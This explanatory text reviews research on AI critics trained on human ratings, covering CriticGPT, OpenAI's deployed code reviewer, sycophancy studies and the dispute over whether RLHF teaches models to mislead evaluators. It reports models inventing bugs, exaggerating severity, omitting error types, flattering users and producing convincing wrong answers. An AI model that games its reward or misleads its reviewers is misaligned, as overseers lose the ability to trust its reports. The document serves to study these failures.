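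### Searching for a longer critique

After training, the team also used the reward model to choose among several critiques of the same answer, generated by a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. This let the team adjust how many problems CriticGPT raised without retraining it.

Since each of CriticGPT's comments follows a quotation from the code, the search can insert the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote another passage and comment on it. The steps are:

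1. Force a first quotation, sample 4 versions of the critique, and keep the 2 with the highest reward.
2. Remove the ending of each kept critique, force another quotation, and sample 4 continuations of each, making 8. Keep the best 2 again.
3. Repeat step 2 twice more.
4. From all 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, choose the one with the highest final score.

The final score is

reward + bonus × number of quoted passages

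For example, the search might produce one critique with two comments and a reward of 1.0, and another with five comments and a reward of 0.4, where each comment has its own quoted passage. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique wins, scoring 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 against 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. They tie at a bonus of 0.2, because the three extra comments lower the reward by 0.6, or 0.2 each.

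McAleese and colleagues tried four sizes of bonus, which led CriticGPT to write critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages. Most of their reported results use the bonus that led to an average of four.

The bonus is the same for true and invented comments, so only the reward model's score can keep the invented ones out. If raters tended to believe a certain kind of false comment, the reward model may not score it lower, and the search will then favour critiques that include it because of the bonus. The search also optimises further against the reward model, on top of PPO. It picks the highest-scoring of many critiques, and some of those score highly because of errors in the reward model.

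The later OpenAI reviewer put the decision in terms of costs to the reader. Trębacz and colleagues wanted it to make comments with the greatest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that would save 30 minutes of tracking down a bug later is worth making if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. If it would save only 6 minutes, it has to be about 94% likely to be correct. A flat bonus per quoted passage is the same in both cases, so the reward model has to separate the serious bugs from the trivial ones.

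Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", since OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks. They let their reviewer miss somewhat more bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. They recommend the opposite for checks used while training a code-writing model, where catching many errors matters more and false alarms are tolerable. CriticGPT's bonus allowed one critic to move between these priorities, but Trębacz and colleagues argue that using a single verifier for both jobs risks failing at both. A code-writing model trained hard against such a verifier might learn overly cautious or stylised habits that make its code harder to review.

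## What CriticGPT got better at, and what it invented or left out

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT on two sets of buggy Python code, and contractors preferred its critiques to human ones on both. Contractors had inserted the bugs in the first set. The second set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, and an earlier rater had noticed and described each one and given the answer a low score. CriticGPT also invented bugs, exaggerated trivial ones and left out some kinds of error. The published results give some evidence about whether training on ratings caused these faults.

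### What the raters preferred

On ChatGPT's own bugs, the comparisons came out as follows.

| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person working alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT over a person working alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

A tie counts as half a win, so 50% means no preference. The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but all three would still lie above 50%. "ChatGPT" here means the ordinary ChatGPT model prompted for a critique.

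OpenAI announced the last result by saying that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, not how often assisted reviewers found more bugs. The contractors comparing the critiques had the earlier rater's description of the bug, so they could judge on more than tone, but their overall score still included style.

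On inserted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On a more direct measure, whether the critique mentioned the inserted bug, CriticGPT and ChatGPT both did much better than the human reviewers. The paper charts these catch rates but doesn't give exact values. To gauge the effect of the training, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and estimated by extrapolation that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without its search procedure. They call this extrapolation naive.

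The human reviewers did poorly even though they reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer, and could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to their not knowing particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. If that order is right, much of the models' lead came from making more comments, which would be a good thing only if the extra comments were mostly true.

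### A second look at "flawless" answers

The team also ran CriticGPT, without search, on a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code, so they were unlike the tasks CriticGPT had trained on. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

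The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques made contractors four times as good at finding mistakes. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share of answers CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged 250 out of 1,000, contractors would have downgraded 60, the same number as if they had reread all 1,000 without help. CriticGPT would then have saved them three-quarters of the reading without helping them find any more bad answers. If it flagged 500, they would have downgraded 120, twice as many as without help.

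A fairer test would have given a second group of contractors the flagged answers without the critiques. This would have separated CriticGPT's ability to pick out suspicious answers from the effect of its critiques on contractors. Some of that effect may be harmful, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing a hallucinated bug. Nobody had independently established which of the downgraded answers were bad. Still, contractors marked down hundreds of answers after reading critiques that pointed out a problem.

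### Did training teach it to pad?

CriticGPT's critiques contained nitpicks and hallucinated bugs much more often than human critiques did, and McAleese and colleagues concede that the rate was "still quite high". Padding could also improve a critic's measured performance, because a contractor checking for one known bug gives the same credit whether the critique lists that bug alone or among five dubious claims. Longer critiques caught more bugs, and models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones.

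Part of the difference between people and models may come from how the team counted spurious claims. It reported the share of critiques with at least one, which rises with length even if the average comment gets no worse. If each comment independently had a 20% chance of being spurious, 36% of two-comment critiques would contain a spurious claim, compared with 59% of four-comment critiques. CriticGPT averaged four quoted passages in its usual setting, and the contractors tended to write fewer comments. The results don't show how much of the difference would remain at equal length.

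Training on critique ratings doesn't seem to have caused the high rate, since ChatGPT hadn't had that training and its critiques had even more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Before the team added search, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT. It made fewer false claims but could miss more of the naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code.

That comparison is slightly unfair to CriticGPT, because the production version of ChatGPT had been trained for longer and on more data. The team therefore trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of the usual chat data, for about as long as CriticGPT. They even chose the checkpoint (a saved stage of training) that was best at mentioning inserted bugs. CriticGPT without search still beat this ChatGPT on both precision and recall on natural bugs. Training on critiques therefore made the critic more accurate and more thorough than a similar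 amount of training on chat answers did.

This is the opposite of the result in the hypothetical scoring example, where padding a critique raised its score. Perhaps CriticGPT's raters caught more of the false comments than the raters in that example, or deducted more for each one they caught. Their instructions to favour concise critiques may also have discouraged padding.

The search procedure made the critiques somewhat longer again. When it was set to favour more comments, CriticGPT found more of the real problems but also made more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues also used the same reward model to search over ChatGPT's critiques, which became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. This suggests that the reward model could not filter out enough bad comments on its own, and that CriticGPT was accurate partly because it had learned not to write them.

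### The errors it learned to leave out

The clearest sign of harm from training is in the paper's appendix, which reports that CriticGPT without search "learns to omit many types of error that were rarer" among the inserted bugs. This is probably because contractors seldom inserted such errors, so the critic earned little reliable reward for reporting them. CriticGPT without search also did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones.

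McAleese and colleagues do not list the error types or say how often the critic omitted each, so the size of the problem is unknown. It is also unclear whether the critic stopped detecting these errors or still detected them but stopped reporting them. When the search forced CriticGPT to quote more passages and comment on them, its critiques covered more of the serious problems in ChatGPT's natural code. This suggests that it could still find some of the errors it had left out, though the search also gave it more attempts at finding each bug.

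Measuring this properly would require an independent way to tell what the model had detected. Like Saunders and colleagues, the team used detectors, in this case ones it had trained to recognise tampered code. It looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest detector was most confidently wrong. If the detector had captured everything the model could detect, critics should have caught very few of the bugs in these cases, but they caught about 54%.

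A critic has an advantage in this comparison because it can make several guesses, and a contractor who knows the bug will recognise the right one. But 54% is a lot to attribute to lucky guesses, and the detectors' scores did little to predict how well critics did in general. This is why McAleese and colleagues doubted that such detectors draw out all of a model's knowledge. A critic that matched such a detector could still be leaving out many bugs it could have found.

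Even the natural bugs in the evaluation give only a partial view of omissions. A rater had already noticed each one, and they were easier for people to find than the inserted bugs. The set excludes subtle mistakes that no rater noticed, so the critic could miss all of them without lowering its score.

### One real vulnerability and several inflated complaints

McAleese and colleagues print CriticGPT's full critique of the function that was supposed to open files only inside "/safedir". Its first comment, on the insecure path check, describes a real vulnerability, but the suggested fix solves only half of the problem. CriticGPT recommended Python's `os.path.commonpath`, which would make the function reject a file in "/safedir_old". But `os.path.commonpath` compares paths as text without resolving symbolic links, and the answer's code doesn't resolve them either, so a symbolic link inside "/safedir"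 could still lead to a file outside it.

In its next comment, CriticGPT criticized the line that opens the file in read mode for ignoring users who need to write to the file. It also wrote that opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. The line does specify a mode, and read mode is the cautious choice, since the question didn't require writing to the file.

CriticGPT also criticised the function for printing a message and returning nothing when an unexpected error occurs. This is a fair but minor complaint, because the calling program receives neither a file nor an error it can respond to. But CriticGPT also warned of leaked sensitive details, "undefined behavior" and security risks, with no evidence that an attacker would ever see the message. It ended by saying that all of these issues must be addressed, although the read mode matters less than the hole in the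 path check.

According to the paper's caption, CriticGPT overstated the severity of the other issues. The rating form had no question about exaggerated severity. Raters who noticed the exaggeration could record a nitpick and rank the critique lower, but raters who believed the security warnings would have no nitpick to record and might rate the critique higher for thoroughness. Exaggeration could therefore earn reward, although a single critique can't show that CriticGPT learned it from the ratings.

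In another printed sample, the code encrypts a message and then throws away its authentication tag, which lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. CriticGPT rightly objected to this. It also claimed that pycryptodome, the encryption library, prefers a different import name from the one in the code. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but don't say which. The claim about the import name is more likely to be hallucinated, because pycryptodome installs under the name the code used, while a separate package uses the other. A rater would have to know the library or look it up to catch this, and unfamiliarity with libraries was one of the weaknesses the team had noticed in its contractors.

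In a third sample, on another piece of encryption code, CriticGPT correctly noticed that the decrypting function returned raw bytes instead of the original string. It also complained that the encrypting function would fail if the message weren't a string, even though the question specified a string. Three examples are too few to estimate a rate, but in most of them the rater had to deal with a useful comment next to a weaker one written in the same urgent tone.

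### People as a filter

To test human–machine teams, the researchers put CriticGPT's critique in the form where contractors normally wrote their own. Contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment, and add new ones. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but edited the wording less often and seldom added a problem that CriticGPT had missed.

Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer spurious claims. On naturally occurring ChatGPT bugs, contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance between coverage and spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any search setting.

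People were better at correcting CriticGPT's false claims than at catching the bugs it missed. To find a missed bug, they still had to review the code from scratch, and a long critique may have made that seem unnecessary. Contractors who used CriticGPT also submitted more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than those working alone, so some of its mistakes ended up in their work.

The filtering did not make the critiques more popular. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's unfiltered critiques to them 62.8% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, and nobody reported comparing the two directly. Contractors may also have deleted some true comments. Still, if raters reliably noticed and disliked spurious claims, removing those claims would probably have made the critiques more popular. The reward model learned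 to predict the same kind of overall preference, which may have been a rather weak guide to accuracy.

### When a test suite knew the right answer

All these results depend on someone's opinion of a critique. McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped people make a decision that a program could check. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming competition problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw both solutions and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

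The critiques made no significant difference, and the small effect in the chart could easily be chance. People did worse as the problems got harder, so a good critic had plenty of room to help.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for the task. They had spent a lot of computation on finding solutions to problems that were hard enough, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. The result doesn't show that the final CriticGPT would have failed, and it has more to do with lack of ability than with misleading raters. But this was the team's only direct test of whether critiques led people to more correct judgements, and it found no reliable benefit.

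The broader goal was to train a better assistant, but the team didn't test whether CriticGPT helped with that. A full test would have meant training one assistant on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then comparing the code they wrote. This would have been expensive, so McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better assistants. They give a reason to doubt this, since critics may remove some human biases but introduce new and consistent ones. If CriticGPT always missed the same kind of error, an assistant trained with its help could learn that such errors aren't penalized.

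### Reward hacking or ordinary error?

Most of CriticGPT's false claims look like ordinary error. ChatGPT, which had no training on critiques, made more of them, and CriticGPT made fewer than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. There is also some evidence that the reward model gave better critiques higher scores, whereas a badly hacked one would tend to favor worse critiques. When the team used the reward model to decide which of the "flawless" answers to recheck first, high-scoring critiques were more likely to reveal a problem and less likely to contain hallucinations.

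Whether the omissions count as reward hacking is less clear. Training made CriticGPT leave out kinds of error that its ratings covered poorly, which developers would not want, and doing so probably raised its reward or at least barely lowered it. But its overall recall on natural bugs was still higher than that of the comparable ChatGPT, so the intended quality hadn't fallen as it does in the later part of Gao and colleagues' curve. CriticGPT seems to have specialised in the bugs that contractors chose rather than hacked its reward, though further training in the same direction could have led to reward hacking.

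McAleese and colleagues published no curve of the reward model's score against an independent measure of quality during training, so it is unclear whether the final critic was well short of the point where quality starts to fall or already past it. A critic past that point can still be better than the model it started from.

The evaluation could also have the same weaknesses as the training. OpenAI drew contractors for both from the same pool, so if that pool tended to believe a certain kind of false security warning, the critic would learn to give such warnings and would score well for them in the evaluation. Checking for a known inserted bug avoids this problem only for that bug. Finding out how much the ratings had overlooked would have required outside experts with enough time to verify every comment and look for missing ones.

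### The reviewer that OpenAI deployed

By late 2025, OpenAI had an AI reviewer in daily use that commented on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Trębacz and colleagues gave it access to the whole codebase and let it run code, whereas CriticGPT had seen only a question and a short answer. In a human evaluation on open-source projects, GPT-5, shown only the changed lines, made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. The model OpenAI had trained specifically for review was less likely to make wrong or unimportant comments.

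OpenAI accepts some omissions in Codex's code reviews to keep the number of comments down. On GitHub, Codex posts only problems in its two highest priority classes, according to *Codex code review in GitHub*. Developers can change this with written instructions, for example by telling it to treat typos in documentation as high priority. These omissions are more open than CriticGPT's because users can read the rule. But users still can't tell whether a review without comments means that the code is fine, that Codex rated a problem too low to post, or that it missed a serious one.

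Severity has also been difficult to get right. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that, while testing a related tool that scans code for security flaws, the company reduced findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90% and false positives by more than 50%. Exaggeration was evidently common enough to track separately, but CriticGPT's rating form had no separate item for it.

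The deployed reviewer also gave OpenAI a new source of feedback. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Authors know their own code and have to live with the result, so they are better informed than most paid raters. But an author may make a harmless change just to resolve a comment, particularly when an AI agent can make it for them. The feedback also covers only the comments that the reviewer posted.

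In a talk about the work, Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge review comments on code that wasn't theirs. She said she had several times thought a comment was wrong even on her own old code, and realised only after an hour of close study that the reviewer was right. A thumbs-down at the start would have counted against a correct report of a subtle bug. Trębacz suggested using reactions from deployment as an extra training signal, but warned that this could bias the system towards what is easy to measure and away from the worst cases.

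OpenAI does have some ways to look for missed bugs. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes have needed bug fixes afterwards, though they give no figures and other improvements could have contributed. They also compare the reviewer's performance on code written by people and by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code and might learn to get around its own checks. People acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but the lower figure could mean that its comments on Codex's code are less accurate, or that people take less care over code they didn't write.

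In a more recent test for omissions, OpenAI decided in advance what the reviewer should find. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a reviewer that follows rules developers write for their own codebase, such as a ban on renaming a message that other programs rely on. In the main test, the reviewer found 98% of the violations it was required to find when it had the rules, and 58.3% in the baseline condition. OpenAI also tested whether it left acceptable changes alone and whether it still caught ordinary bugs that no rule mentioned. The second of these checks tests for the failure seen in CriticGPT, which got better at the bugs its trainers had specified and neglected others. Srikanth gives no figures for either check, but reports that broad rules could easily produce unnecessary comments and recommends starting with two or three narrow ones.

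## Agreeable feedback and persuasive wrong answers: two studies of training on human approval

CriticGPT's published results don't show how much the ratings led it to exaggerate some problems and leave others unmentioned. Two studies of ordinary assistants looked more directly at how training on human approval affects a model. In the first, assistants adjusted their feedback on a text to suit the user's opinion of it. In the second, models trained for approval became better at defending wrong answers, though other researchers dispute whether normal training would have this effect. Neither study trained a critic on ratings of its critiques, so the findings apply to critics only by analogy.

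### Feedback that follows the user's opinion

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. All five are long out of date, so the study's methods are now more useful than its scores.

In the feedback test, the team asked each assistant to comment on a maths solution, a short argument or a poem. The first request gave no opinion. Later requests added a sentence such as "I really like the argument", "I wrote the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The text itself stayed the same, so its quality couldn't explain any change in the comments. GPT-4 then judged whether each new comment was more positive than the first one. The sycophancy score is

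share of comments more positive than the first when the user favours the text − the same share when the user doesn't

If those shares were 80% and 15%, the score would be 65 points. An assistant that ignored the user's opinion would score about zero. The assistants consistently praised a text more when the user liked it or had written it, and were harsher when the user disliked it. This happened even with maths solutions, whose correctness is objective.

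In one published example, Claude 2 gave feedback on an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all the visible colours. When the user liked the argument, Claude 2 called it strong and its key premise accurate. When the user disliked it, Claude 2 called the premise flawed because sunlight "does not contain a true mix of all visible wavelengths". The premise is correct, so Claude 2 invented an error to match the user's opinion, which is the equivalent of hallucinating a bug in a code review.

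But the score measures tone, and a kindly worded comment can still list every mistake. The score also depends on how GPT-4 rates positivity. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and identified five ways of measuring sycophancy. They object that current research doesn't evaluate how people perceive the responses.

A version for code critics could avoid both problems by using inserted bugs. Researchers would give the critic the same buggy program with and without a remark that the code looks fine, then count how often it mentions the bug in each case. The remark is needed because a critic can only agree with an individual rater's opinion if something reveals that opinion. CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer, so at most it could learn what raters tended to believe. A critic that reviews pull requests often reads the author's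 description of the change, which usually implies that the change works.

### What the preference data rewards

To find out whether human ratings encourage this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. For each pair of responses, GPT-4 judged which was more truthful, which was more concise, which agreed better with the user's beliefs, and so on through 23 features. The team then fitted the formula

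P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of that feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much raters reward that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference between the two rewards written as a sum of one term per feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out set, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

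Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response a rater chose, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability that a response would be chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

These six-point effects add up. Suppose truthfulness, agreement and an authoritative tone each raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. In 56% of comparisons, a false response that is agreeable and authoritative would then beat a true response that is neither. A reward model fitted to such choices would score the false response higher, and training would favour it.

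Some of this agreement is harmless. The feature covers preferences as well as beliefs, so a vegetarian recipe for a user who asked for one would count as a better match. The raters compared general chat responses, and people judging critiques of code may reward different things. Anyone with a set of critique comparisons could run the same analysis on features such as "more comments", "more alarming" and "names the inserted bug".

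### Optimising for a higher score

Sharma and colleagues next examined the effects of selecting a model's outputs, or training the model, to score well with the reward model used to train Claude 2. That reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

The milder method was to sample up to 32 responses from an earlier model and keep the one the reward model scored highest. This made the responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the responses were even less sycophantic when the team placed a request for truthfulness before each conversation that the same reward model scored. The reward model could therefore favour honest responses more than it normally did.

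Reinforcement learning gave different results. As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model gave more sycophantic feedback and repeated the user's mistakes more often. In a separate training run with another reward model, sycophantic feedback increased again and the model adopted the user's wrong answers more often, but repeating mistakes showed no clear trend. Of the three behaviors, only sycophantic feedback, the closest to a critic's work, increased in both runs.

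Sycophancy seems to be several traits rather than one that training increases or decreases. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed types across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the model's text identified the type 57.8% of the time, whereas the model's internal activations separated the types perfectly from layer 14 onward. A critic that maintains its comments when a developer objects might therefore still criticize code less when the developer praises it.

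Ratings may not be the original cause either, since Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text seldom abandoned a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did so to some extent. When the objection named another answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included imitation of written examples as well as training on preferences, so a critic could learn to give in to objections before anyone rated its critiques.

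### When the agreeable answer is well written

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people reliably prefer the truth. If people did, collecting more ratings would fix a sycophantic reward model. The researchers used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when seen from space. For each one, they compared a response that convincingly agreed with the user against responses that corrected the user.

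The Claude 2 reward model rated the agreeable response above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so this probably reflects a preference for detail as well as for agreement. The model usually rated corrections that explained why the user was wrong above the agreeable response, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeable response higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

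These agreeable responses were unusually persuasive. The researchers had instructed a model to write them, then used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The human raters were not the users who supposedly held the misconception, so they had no belief to defend. They were choosing between two plausible arguments on an unfamiliar subject. A contractor rating critiques of code that uses an encryption library they have never used would be in a similar position, and could prefer a long explanation of why the code is safe to a single sentence reporting a real bug.

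### What an AI reviewer is told about the code

An AI code reviewer's verdict can also change with information that has no bearing on whether the code is safe. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight language models the same pieces of code in three programming languages and varied only the accompanying text. They asked whether each piece was safe or vulnerable, and changed one of three things:

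- **The author:** for example, a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, or a newly hired junior developer.
- **The task:** wording that suggested a routine check against security standards, or a search for threats.
- **An earlier verdict:** a previous analysis that had found the code safe, or vulnerable.

Every model was susceptible. Susceptibility, a measure based on how far the rates of catches and false alarms differed between the reassuring and alarming versions, averaged 33.2% for the task wording, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Most models found fewer vulnerabilities after reassuring information, but some found more when that information was about the author or an earlier verdict. Susceptibility was generally 1.3 to 2 times as high for vulnerabilities that required reasoning about what the code does as for those with a recognisable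 surface pattern.

The alarming versions raised catches and false alarms by almost the same amount, so precision hardly changed and the models were no better at telling safe code from unsafe code. As an invented example, suppose a model flags 40 of 100 vulnerable programs and 30 of 100 safe ones when given the reassuring version, and 70 and 60 when given the alarming one. It catches far more vulnerable programs, but the share of its warnings that are correct falls from 57% to 54%. Shahriar and colleagues also found that models often changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable but could not identify the real vulnerability. Counting only verdicts would credit these as catches, even though they would send a developer looking for the wrong problem.

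The team limited explanations to 10 words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning. It also deliberately left out sycophancy, which it defines as deferring to a belief the user has stated. A job title or an earlier report is a subtler cue, and the study doesn't show whether training on ratings made the models respond to such cues. Still, widely used review tools pass this kind of information to the model. CodeRabbit, for example, includes the pull request's title, description and commit messages.

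Ratings could strengthen the effect if raters see the same information as the critic. A rater who trusts the principal engineer may reward a short, approving critique, and the critic would learn that approval gets higher ratings when the code's author is senior. Hiding the author's identity from both the rater and the critic would prevent this. Descriptions of what the code is meant to do are harder to hide, because a reviewer needs them to recognise a bug.

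### Training models to win approval

Sharma and colleagues showed that people sometimes prefer a persuasive falsehood, but they did not show that training a model on human approval makes people worse at spotting one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using one reading task and one programming task.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python solution to a hard problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the solution was correct and could write and run their own tests.

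The evaluators' verdicts could be checked. Several people without a time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, an average of 34 per problem.

The team trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, the algorithm also used to train CriticGPT. For the reading task, it tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the team based the reward on how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests and 0 otherwise.

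That substitute tracked human verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people and 0.49 between people and the full set of tests. But using it meant that the programming model trained only on an imitation of raters' habits, not on actual ratings.

After training, the models were barely more accurate, if at all, but evaluators approved their answers more often.

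| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong about these more often than chance. They put no less effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

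As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. These models became more accurate, and approval of their wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### How the wrong answers got past people

In the reading task, the untrained model often undermined itself, for instance by defending one answer and then switching to the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. Both models made up evidence, but the trained model's was more believable. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

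In the programming task, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. In one example, the untrained model's mistake was in a short, clearly named function, where evaluators could easily find it. The trained model's program used tangled nested loops. It passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

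Evaluators also liked to start by looking for code that might read past the end of a list. The trained model made this error less often, so the shortcut became less useful.

A critic could adapt to its raters' habits in a similar way. If raters confirm a comment by checking that the quoted line exists and that the named function behaves roughly as described, training could favour comments that get these details right but reach a wrong conclusion. The programming result also suggests that an assistant trained on hurried ratings may give critics code with fewer obvious mistakes, and a critic would be most useful on the bugs that remain.

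### The dispute over the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue that much of the effect may come from faults in the experiment. They had planned to build on the study and found the problems while rerunning its code. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, but they dispute the claim that Wen and colleagues observed this under standard training.

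The first problem is that the reward models for the reading task did not have access to the passage. They scored each argument using only the question and the possible answers, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

The model in training also had too little information, because the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and it judged the text insufficient in about 86–88% of cases. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly by reading more carefully, but it can still learn to argue better.

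Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, rewrote the prompts, and had the model reason before answering. In the original study, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. In the repaired version, it rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

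A further run makes the cause less clear. The team kept the new model and prompts but again withheld most of the passage. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the missing text mattered, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. This run doesn't support that, because changing the model and prompts was enough to remove the pattern. They didn't test the two changes separately.

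The re-analysis also did not repeat the human experiments. The repaired model gave fewer wrong answers, but nobody has measured whether people find the remaining ones more convincing than before. The finding that the original evaluators approved more wrong answers still stands, but the re-analysis calls into question whether a model trained with adequate information would have the same effect.

The evidence against the programming result is weaker. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense programs that are hard to read. But they did not retrain a programming model, and in the version on the online forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

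That version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, the original team, who say that they designed the reward models to be flawed but never prompted or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people. They withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. They still call the effect unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

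The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing, because the study's own evaluators had three minutes with the full passage. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier work that inspired this design had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

A table in the paper's appendix lists what the reward models received, and the passage is not on the list, although Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions the missing passage or the shortened text. But the table also leaves the passage out of the trained model's input, and that model did see part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what happened.

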